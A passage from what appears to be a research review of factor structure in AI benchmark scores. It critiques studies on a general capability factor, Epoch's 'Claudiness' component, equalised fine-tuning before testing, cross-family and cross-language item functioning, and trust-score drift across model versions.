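Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because different causes can produce the same correlations. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that pupils' scores on different tests were correlated, and he attributed this to a general factor of intelligence. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. He used dice experiments to show that overlapping small causes can produce the same correlations.

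In Thomson's theory, the mind contains a large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Applied to AI, suppose there are N small, unrelated skills, each with a variance of 1 across models, and a benchmark score is the sum of the skills it uses. The first benchmark uses a share p₁ of the skills and the second a share p₂. Their variances are p₁N and p₂N. If the selections are independent, they have about p₁p₂N skills in common, and this is also their covariance. Therefore

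**correlation = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂**

This is the one-factor formula, with √p₁ and √p₂ as the loadings. Benchmarks that use 81% and 64% of the skills have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, so they correlate at 0.72. An analyst would find a clean general factor even though the skills are unrelated. If coding benchmarks shared more skills with one another than expected by chance, a group factor would also appear.

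*Measuring mental capacity* calls Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", though they explain how the brain works very differently. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a test that goes beyond correlations. If two factors explained scores on ten benchmarks, every AI model's expected scores would lie on a plane in ten-dimensional space, whereas thousands of small skills would impose no such limit. Researchers could estimate expected scores closely by running each AI model on the benchmarks many times. But an AI model may also score consistently higher or lower on one benchmark than the factors predict. Factor analysis treats these deviations as error too, but they would not average out over repeated runs, so they would make the result less clear.

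Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that the correlations in Thomson's theory come mostly from assuming that every element can contribute to every test, not from chance. This assumption makes the pool of elements a general ability divided into parts. Tredoux also points out that the steps in hard problems depend on each other, so independent elements can't simply add up to a solution.

The objection is a fair criticism of Thomson's claims about chance, but the two accounts still have different implications for deployment. In Thomson's account, the correlation between two tasks depends on how many skills they share. Suppose real coding work uses all the skills of the second benchmark plus an equal number that no benchmark uses, such as recovering after a user interrupts. Its correlation with the first benchmark would then be 0.51, compared with 0.72 for the second benchmark.

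### Epoch's "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive and fairly even. The twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the component have weights ranging from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

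The second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. These are its largest weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
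| VPCT | Physical reasoning about images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at *agentic* tasks, in which it takes many steps with tools, and worse at vision and hard mathematics than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. The five lowest all came from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component isn't another measure of overall strength. The five Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern may not describe Anthropic's current ones.

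Missing scores are a reason for caution. Epoch used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, taking the best result where a model had several reasoning settings. It applied a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, then filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. For a model with only eight scores, it filled in more than half of the values this way. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models, so filling the gaps could make the Claude family look more uniform than it is and strengthen the second component. But parallel analysis can also miss a modest component when another is strong, so the borderline result could be wrong in either direction.

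#### Deep or contingent

Epoch uses the two components to ask why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a *deep* world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a *contingent* world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but scores rise together because customers want models with many capabilities and developers work on all of them. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, resembles the contingent case. Early large language models are closer to the deep case, since they learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

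Differences in developers' total budgets can produce the same correlations between benchmark scores as differences in general ability, even if no skill helps with any other. The scores therefore look almost the same under either explanation.

Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but acknowledges that such data might still improve other skills.

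Developers can raise scores on chosen benchmarks by selecting training data to match them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top 10%, and keeps only that share of the text for training. If developers select data this way for many benchmarks at once, the scores will rise together whether or not the skills being tested are related. A shared ability could still play a part, since well-chosen text might improve that too.

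### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for particular tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed this difference in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They scored 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, first as released and then after *fine-tuning* (further training) on each benchmark's training questions. For each model and benchmark, they made five passes through the same training questions at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

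They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Benchmarks compared | Mean τ as released | Mean τ after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Question-answering benchmarks with each other | 0.61 | 0.83 |
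| Language-understanding benchmarks with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions Open with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Without ties, two benchmarks with a τ of 0.52 rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and two with a τ of 0.76 rank 88% in the same order. After the extra training, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Among the 26 Qwen models alone, that share rose from 74% to 93%.

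These results are evidence against test preparation being the main source of the correlations. Developers had prepared their models for different tests, which made the rankings disagree, and removing that difference strengthened the general factor. Some smaller components, perhaps including Epoch's second one, may therefore reflect what each developer trained for more than they reflect separate abilities.

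The remaining general factor correlated with the amount of computation used in the models' original training. It also matched how well the models predicted ordinary text. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, were ranked before any fine-tuning by how well they predicted text written in 2025. This ranking agreed with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. All the models were released before 2025, so they could not have memorised that text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning revealed a real difference between the models rather than creating one. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models, with a τ of 0.51.

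The size of the general factor may differ for other sets of models and benchmarks. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that wide strengthens a general factor. Fine-tuning may also have reduced noise in weak models' scores by raising them above guessing. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks that had problems, such as showing no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

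Most people use a model as its developer released it, so uneven preparation persists in deployment. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use, and equal preparation for choosing a model to adapt. The same models' abilities could therefore be loosely related in a general chatbot but closely related in products whose makers fine-tune them for each task.

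Uneven preparation for benchmarks is unlikely to go away by itself. *Leaderboard Incentives* models competition between developers as a game and proves that under current benchmarks it has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. If all models are tuned equally before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

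#### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, so models have to be fine-tuned on substitutes, and the choice of substitute affects their scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on four different sets of reasoning problems, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the set. They therefore replaced fine-tuning with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

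Wang and Heckel first trained the model on a single question with a known answer, which taught it the format. They then trained it on the rest of the benchmark without the answers. The model answered each question 32 times, and the training rewarded the most common answer. To check that this did more than fit the model to particular questions, they trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

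The method raised the correlation between models' results on two mathematics benchmarks with different formats, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. GSM8K requires a written answer to a school problem, and MathQA offers multiple choices. Results on another two benchmarks were already closely correlated and remained so.

Equal preparation also removed most of the apparent benefit of some specialised training. Versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning reportedly scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but the gap almost vanished after every version went through the two stages. The earlier scores came from the papers that introduced the models, so differences in test conditions could explain part of the 27-point gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger model, kept its lead, so some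 training seems to add more than familiarity with the test.

Familiarity also mattered in medicine. On a benchmark of hospital cases, the small model Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9% to 42.3%, and the medical model MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. At least one model needed the first stage, because without it the model answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. But Wang and Heckel gave the models all the information in a single prompt and did not test the version in which a model has to ask for examinations and laboratory results. The method also doesn't suit code generation, where the most common answer doesn't help identify the correct one. Their evidence therefore leaves out two tasks close to actual use.

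### A causal order among abilities

Scores could also move together because one ability improves another. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It concluded that general problem-solving ability improves instruction following, which in turn improves mathematical reasoning.

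Their method relies on the fact that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Within each base model's family, they first used independent component analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that looks for sources of variation that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. They then looked for three factors that relate to the benchmarks in the same way in every family and that can be put in an order where each depends only on earlier factors and its own source. For models built on Llama-3-8B, for example, the second equation is

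**instruction following = 2.76 × general ability + 24 × independent source**

The independent source has a variance of 1. Its large coefficient means that fine-tuning can change instruction following a great deal without changing general ability.

The causal interpretation depends on several assumptions:

- Benchmark scores are weighted sums of the three factors, with the same weights in every family. This is close to metric invariance.
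- The factors affect each other linearly, in one direction and in the same order in every family, although the strength of the effects can differ.
- Once the base model is fixed, nothing else affects several factors at once, so the sources are independent.
- The sources do not follow a bell curve, because otherwise the method could not tell them apart.

The third assumption is the hardest to accept. Developers who fine-tune a model for instruction following may add mathematics problems to the same training data. Both scores would then rise together, and a researcher using the method could mistake the developers' habits for an effect of one ability on another. Jin and colleagues allow for some dependence between the sources and measure it with a coefficient that would be 0 if the assumption held exactly. It was 0.04 for the four families they used, two based on Llama models and two on Qwen2.5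 models. They had dropped a fifth family, based on Qwen2-7B, because it didn't fit as well, and the relation between factors and benchmarks also did not hold for some other base models.

The result depends on the choice of families. A web summary, also titled *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), reports that when two more base models were added to the analysis, the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The effect of general ability on instruction following is therefore uncertain, but the link from instruction following to mathematics held up better.

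Jin and colleagues tested that second link by fine-tuning four models on about 500 instruction-following examples.

| Base model | Instruction-following score, before and after | Hard mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16%, 63% | 13%, 12% |

They regard the experiment as support for the link, but mathematics scores improved in only the two Qwen models. Even those models may not have become better at mathematics. Jin and colleagues point out that a mathematics benchmark also requires a model to present its answer correctly, so part of any gain may come from following instructions better. That part of the link would matter much less in live use, where a person can read a correct answer in any layout.

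### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct evidence would come from changing one skill and measuring the others. In the small fine-tuning experiment by Jin and colleagues, instruction-following scores rose by 17 to 47 points, while scores on a set of varied reasoning tasks changed by no more than 3. This looks more like separate abilities than a single one, but 500 examples is very little training. A larger experiment could train copies of one base model on mathematics, coding and medicine separately. If there is a shared ability, each copy should improve at everything. If the correlation is contingent, each should improve only at the subject it was trained on. If Thomson's account is right, each should improve more at tasks that share more skills with that subject.

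Researchers could test whether scale causes the correlations by training models with the same amount of computation on different mixtures of data. If the correlations nearly disappeared, differences in scale would have been their main cause. Researchers could test the effect of format by asking the same questions as multiple-choice and as free-text problems. If mathematics and science scores correlated strongly only when both tests used the same format, that would suggest that the format is responsible.

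It is hard to tell whether scores move together because of a shared ability or because developers invest in many skills at once. Epoch AI proposes building a benchmark of an unusual skill that models have not been trained on, and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the selection of benchmarks.

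Records from live use could help show why the scores are correlated. No developer had reason to train a model to follow a company's private procedures, whereas many probably did train models to answer customers' emails. If general benchmark scores predicted success equally well on both tasks, after allowing for noise in the outcomes, a shared ability would be the better explanation. If they predicted success only on the emails, the correlations would be more likely to come from developers' choices about what to improve.

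## How the structure changes across model generations, families and languages

Researchers have not directly compared the groupings in tests and live use, but they have checked whether the groupings hold under smaller changes, keeping the tests roughly the same while varying the model generation, the model family or the language of the questions. If a grouping no longer holds after one of these changes, it is unlikely to hold in deployment, where the tasks, users and software all change together. Holding across every generation of models is much weaker evidence that a grouping will hold in deployment, because it could still depend on something that all the tests share and live use lacks, such as complete instructions at the start.

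### A general factor that rose and fell

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor in AI benchmark scores, G, was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and then weakened. Krakauer measured G as the first principal component of published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. In his account, G peaked when developers were all building larger versions of much the same model, and weakened as they began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before they answer.

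Only 42% of the cells in his score matrix contain a score, so the main results come from only the 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU (broad knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). He split these models by release date.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
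|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The last column corrects an apparent error in the calculation. The eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks should add up to 4, but the printed ones add up to more. They seem to come from dividing by the number of models, N, when standardising the scores and by N − 1 when calculating their covariances. This multiplies every eigenvalue by N/(N − 1), which inflates it by a third with four models and by half with three. The paper's appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, exactly as this explanation predicts. After correction, the second eigenvalue of the first period is below 1, so it no longer passes the Kaiser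 rule as Krakauer states it, while that of the last period still does. The error doesn't affect the percentages, because it inflates every eigenvalue in a period by the same factor.

The small number of models is a much more serious problem. The fall to 64% rests on four models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to nearly 1. Small panels also produce large first components by chance. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is close to what unrelated benchmarks would give. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor in this period, but he still reports the 64% in his abstract.

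He also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the components at each step. The first component always accounted for more than 90% of the variance, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3% with all 22 models included. He explains that the older models outweigh the four newest ones and hide the decline. Pooling generations also inflates correlations, so neither figure is a good estimate of how closely abilities are related among recent models.

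#### The fall from 92% to 80%

The decline between the two middle periods has better support, because they include eight and seven models. Adding GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, leaves seven models in each period, and the share then falls from 92% to 77%. But with so few models, the difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 is smaller than its standard error.

Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain the decline, because there is almost no trend within a six-month period. The later period did last six months, but the earlier one lasted thirteen, and he estimates that scores were rising by between 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. Part of the 92% may therefore come from combining older and newer models in the same period.

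The earlier period also covered a wide range of ability, including both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. A narrower range lowers correlations by itself. If the benchmark-specific part of the scores stays the same, a 45% smaller spread of general ability is enough to lower the correlations from 0.90 to 0.73. The mid-2024 models could have been closer together in ability. Their average score had also risen from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for differences on the easier benchmarks.

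#### Removing the time trend

To remove the effect of progress over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed the residuals. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. Across the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71. Only the first of the two leading components met the parallel analysis threshold.

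The paper's most solid result is that the general factor reflects more than newer models beating older ones, although a linear trend can't remove all the effects of uneven progress. Krakauer also treats 77% as the current figure for the field, partly because it matches the figure for mid-2024. But at least 14 of the 19 models date from the two middle periods, so 77% is closer to an average over those years. It also predates the current models, and developers have since moved on from several of these benchmarks because the best models score near the maximum.

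The paper gives conflicting figures on whether the number of dimensions grew. According to one passage, effective dimensionality on the five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. But the final components account for 90.0%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6% of the variance, which gives an effective dimensionality of 1.23, the same figure as in the paper's discussion. For a value of 1.9, the first component could account for at most 73%. According to the same passage, the number of components needed for 99% of the variance rose to five, but four are enough in the final table. The higher numbers are probably left over from an earlier version with fewer GPQA scores, so they are not evidence for a new dimension.

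#### The direction of the factor

A general factor can stay equally strong while the weights of the benchmarks in it change. Krakauer measured this change as the angle between the first component before and after each new model joined the sample. With four benchmarks, adding a model never rotated the component by more than 0.57 degrees, but with five, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 6.4 degrees, which he calls "The Great Rotation".

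His description of the turn as ten times larger than any earlier step is true only in comparison with the four-benchmark analysis, since most steps with five benchmarks were between 1 and 3 degrees. His check also suggests that the turn reflects one unusual model more than a new era. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the component by 5.58 degrees, almost as much as adding it had, and removing the much older GPT-4 turned it by 3.35. Even after a turn of 6.4 degrees, the component has a congruence of 0.99 with its previous direction.

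Krakauer attributes the rotation to tools such as code interpreters, which take over routine work and leave the model to reason about knowledge, but he also notes that these benchmarks were designed for models without tools. As further evidence, he reports that HumanEval's weight dropped to 0.20. That figure comes from a separate analysis that adds a sixth benchmark and covers only nine models. Among the 19 models, HumanEval's weight is 0.45, about the same as every other benchmark's. Because the two analyses use different sets of benchmarks and models, he can't attribute the drop to time.

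#### Trade-offs that arithmetic would produce anyway

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, where a model gains in one skill at the expense of another.

An average close to that would appear with or without specialisation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. The five remainders for each model then add up to about zero, and if one is high, the others have to be low on average. For k benchmarks with equal weights and equal remaining variances,

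**average correlation of the remainders = −1 / (k − 1)**

With five benchmarks, this is −0.25.

Only the differences between pairs are informative. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. These pairs also had the highest correlations after he removed the time trend, at 0.86 and 0.90. He calls the two groups reasoning and execution, but they could just as well be hard tests and easy tests, because the models of this period were reaching the ceiling on GSM8K and HumanEval first. The MATH and GPQA pair was also less stable. Between the two middle periods, the correlation of its remainders fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while that for GSM8K and HumanEval fell only from 0.41 to 0.32. With seven models in each period, even the larger change could be due to chance, particularly since there were ten pairs in which a large change could have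 appeared.

### Trust scores in twelve model versions

The benchmarks so far measure what a model can do. For deployment, people also want to know whether a model is truthful, fair and safe, and organisations often assume that one version's scores on these qualities also apply to the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Moving Target*. They ran three successive versions from each of four lines of open models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on one benchmark for truthfulness, two for social bias and two for safety. Each benchmark had 200 fixed questions and three prompt templates, for 180 evaluations across the twelve models.

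Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one version to the next. Chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.22 points, under the simplifying assumption that all the results are independent. Almost half of the changes (47.5%) were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third versions, while Gemma's score on one of the bias tests rose from 30.3% to 65.0%. The average change was 11.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Mistral.

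From one generation to the next, 55% of the pairs of lines changed places in the trustworthiness ranking, slightly more than the 50% expected from random reordering. This estimate is rough because there are only four lines, but it does not support the idea that one brand stays ahead.

Fan and colleagues focus on score levels, but their published table also has enough data to correlate the benchmarks across the twelve versions. The ten correlations average only 0.11, and three are negative, whereas nearly all the capability benchmarks correlate strongly with one another. Only the two safety tests correlate closely, at 0.91, or 0.78 without the first Yi model, which did badly on both. Both tests ask for a yes-or-no judgement, so a model's general readiness to answer yes could explain some of the agreement.

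Twelve versions from four lines are too few to rule out a modest general factor. Some of the scores are very noisy. On one bias test, where guessing would score 50%, the versions scored between 49.5% and 58.3%, about as much variation as chance produces with 200 questions. Fan and colleagues also used non-standard forms of four of the five benchmarks and tested only models with up to 12 billion parameters.

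They also report that changes in truthfulness and fairness had a correlation of 0.59, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.74. That interval accounts for random variation in the answers but not for the small number of transitions. With only eight transitions, an observed correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9.

### Keeping a scale while tests and models change

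Comparing generations is difficult partly because the tests change along with the models. Federiakin points out that general-ability estimates from the first and second versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard aren't comparable because the second has harder benchmarks. BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, appears at least partly in both, so he suggests anchoring the comparison by giving the shared tasks the same loadings and intercepts in the two versions.

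*Growing Pains* presents a similar method for extending benchmark suites. The method keeps the estimated characteristics of earlier questions fixed and uses a set of anchor questions to place each new benchmark on the existing scale. In experiments with suites built from the Open LLM Leaderboard and MMLU, this largely preserved the rankings from full evaluation at a lower cost. But fixing the characteristics of old questions assumes that they work the same way for new models. If developers start training on material close to the anchor questions, those questions become easier for new models only, and the method will overestimate those models' ability.

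The obvious check is to estimate the questions' difficulty and discrimination separately for each generation. Keao Xu's *Benchmark drift* (2026), a student project at Stanford, addresses this topic for both generations and model families on the leaderboard's second version, but it is at best a starting point. Zheng and Yang (2026) compare related work in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* and judge that the project only partly covers family differences at equal ability, with no validation on held-out models and no matched controls.

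### Model families and near-ties

Zheng and Yang added both safeguards in their own study of whether questions favour particular model families. They used answers to single questions from five benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, and sorted the models by name into Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Divide the accounts that uploaded the models into two halves.
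2. In one half, estimate how much easier or harder each question is for each family than the models' abilities would predict. This is differential item functioning (DIF), with families as the groups.
3. Keep the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families. Make this selection separately within each subject and level of difficulty, and weight the questions so that every subject and level counts as much as before.
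4. Score models from the other half of the accounts on these questions. Then swap the two halves and repeat.

Any shorter test will reorder some models, so they also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same length, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. They focused especially on near-ties, pairs of models from different families and accounts that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

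| Benchmark | Rank correlation with the full test (Kendall's τ) | Near-ties reversed on low-DIF questions | Near-ties reversed on random subsets (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switching order. Among near-ties, though, 31% to 47% switched. On every benchmark except WinoGrande, that share was far higher than on a typical random subset of questions, and none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than one point on the full test predicted the order on the low-DIF questions little better than chance.

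Family differences explain only part of this excess. Near-ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often on low-DIF questions than on random subsets, so low-DIF questions must differ from the rest in some way unrelated to families. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. The excess over random subsets also depends on how one adjusts for ability. On these four benchmarks, it ranged from 7.5 to 23.1 points with a different statistical method, instead of 16.9 to 28.6.

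Some questions favour certain model families, and this pattern reappears in new models. Estimates from the two halves of the accounts correlated at between 0.31 and 0.59, depending on the benchmark. But no single family gained from the selection on all five benchmarks, and when two language models labelled the questions by content, no type of content explained the pattern. Zheng and Yang do not call the questions unfair, because a family could be better at some narrow skill that their adjustment missed. That adjustment already needed between 8 and 128 dimensions to predict single answers well.

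The study's statistical model lets a question's difficulty vary between families, but holds fixed how strongly the answer depends on ability. In measurement invariance terms, the study is evidence that intercepts differ between families, but it leaves open whether loadings do. A company's workload is also a weighted selection of tasks, so a one-point lead on a public benchmark is a weak reason to prefer one family to another. The researchers chose the low-DIF questions deliberately, though, and an ordinary workload might reverse fewer near-ties.

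### The same questions in other languages

Translation comes closer to a change of operating conditions, because the same models answer the same questions in different languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks. They gave 102 models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and gave 103 models 400 general-knowledge questions in 7 languages. The researchers estimated the characteristics of every question separately in each language.

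Some of these characteristics carried over much better than others. The figures below are average rank correlations between pairs of languages.

| Characteristic of a question | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Chance that even a very weak model gets it right | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Questions that are hard in one language tend to be hard in another, more consistently in science and medicine than in the humanities or business. But a question that separates strong models from weak ones in English is barely more likely than any other to do so in Swahili. This ability to separate models, called discrimination, is the least stable characteristic across languages. It also matters most for correlations, because it corresponds to a factor loading.

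Discrimination is hard to estimate from about a hundred models, as the simulations by Jiang and colleagues would suggest, and noisy estimates lower correlations. Dhar and colleagues therefore estimated the characteristics again in each half of the models and report strong agreement between the halves within each language. If that holds for discrimination, noise can't be the main reason for the disagreement between languages.

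Even the difficulty of individual questions varied considerably between languages. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English in 48.3% of the mathematics problems they tested and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions. For a model that started with a 50% chance of answering correctly, DIF shifted that chance by about 38 percentage points on average in the affected questions. Swahili had the highest rate in general knowledge, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest in mathematics, at 63%. They used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors, so the result depends on those questions really being stable.

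Model rankings were fairly stable across languages. Dhar and colleagues used difficulty alone to select the most informative half of the questions in one language, then used that half to rank new models in another. The resulting ranking correlated with the full-test ranking at 0.95 in mathematics and 0.88 in general knowledge. In mathematics, careful selection added little, since a random half of the questions does about as well.

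Rankings can be stable even when individual questions are not, because a total score averages over hundreds of questions. This averaging could also keep the correlations between whole benchmarks stable. A mathematics test in Swahili might load on the general factor just as strongly as the English version, even if different questions account for the loading. Dhar and colleagues did not test this, and could not have done so with only two benchmarks. A few questions chosen to represent a larger test do not benefit from the same averaging.

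### What recurs and what depends on the sample

The most repeatable finding is a general factor among capability benchmarks. Krakauer found it in both periods with enough models to test, and again after removing the time trend. Hardy and colleagues found it in thousands of mostly small open models, which overlap little with the commercial models that dominate Krakauer's sample. Coarse rankings also held after removing half the questions and, with somewhat more disagreement, after changing the language.

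The share of variance explained by the general factor doesn't carry over in the same way. It has ranged from 66% to more than 90%, depending on which benchmarks are included and how widely the models differ in ability and age. A figure from a deployment study would therefore be hard to interpret on its own. For example, a drop in the first component's share from 90% on a public leaderboard to 77% in live use would be no larger than the difference between Krakauer's figures for the same five benchmarks with and without the time trend.

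Smaller factors are even less repeatable. In Epoch AI's data, the second component separated agentic tasks from vision and very hard mathematics, while in Krakauer's it separated school mathematics and short programs from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Both components have hard mathematics at one end, but they could not have matched because Krakauer's main analyses included no agentic tasks. A forecaster who used either component to predict how a model's coding and mathematics skills differ in practice would be relying on one particular set of models and tests.

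Trust benchmarks may not belong to the same structure. The weak correlations among the twelve versions that Fan and colleagues tested are tentative evidence, but they agree with the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* in which warmer models made more errors while their benchmark scores barely changed. Several studies support inferring from strong mathematics scores that a model will also be good at programming, but there is no comparable support for inferring that it will be truthful or fair, even before it is deployed.

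## How conditions of use can alter the correlations

Translating a benchmark changes only the language of the questions, whereas in live use the software, the user's behaviour and the mix of tasks all change together. Many of these changes lower scores without altering the groupings, and the factor equation helps to identify which ones do alter them.

Suppose that differences in general ability give models' mathematics and coding scores a standard deviation of 20 points each, and that independent factors specific to each benchmark add variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each benchmark then has a variance of 400 + 100 = 500, and the covariance is 400, so the two correlate at 400/500 = 0.80. The table shows how five changes would affect that correlation. In the changes where models gain or lose different amounts, those amounts have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated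 to ability.

| Change in use | Part of the equation affected | New correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Every model loses ten points | Intercepts | 0.80 |
| Each model gains or loses its own amount, the same on both tasks | Factor values | 0.83 |
| Each model gains or loses its own amount, on coding only | Coding's error, permanently | 0.73 |
| General ability makes half as much difference to coding | Coding's loading | 0.63 |
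| Luck adds noise to both scores | Both errors, at random | 0.67 |

In the second row, some models move up the ranking and others move down, but the correlation rises slightly because the two scores have more in common. Only the third and fourth changes break a grouping. If a model's own gain or loss extended to several kinds of work, such as everything done in a web browser, those kinds of work would form a new group factor.

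Noise doesn't change the relationship between the abilities, and repeated runs can distinguish noise from lasting shifts. Averaging four runs per model reduces the variance added by noise from 100 to 25 and raises the correlation to 0.76, but it doesn't remove a lasting shift.

Detecting such changes takes many models. In the earlier example, distinguishing a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.50 took about 26 models, even with the same models in both conditions. Most of the experiments below have far fewer.

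### Harness and tools

A better harness can affect the correlations even if it helps every model equally. Suppose two models score 50% and 80% with a basic harness, and a better one raises both by the same amount on the log-odds scale. If the first model now scores 95%, the second scores about 99%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 4, so noise makes up more of the difference between scores, as on any saturated benchmark. A harness may also suit some models better than others.

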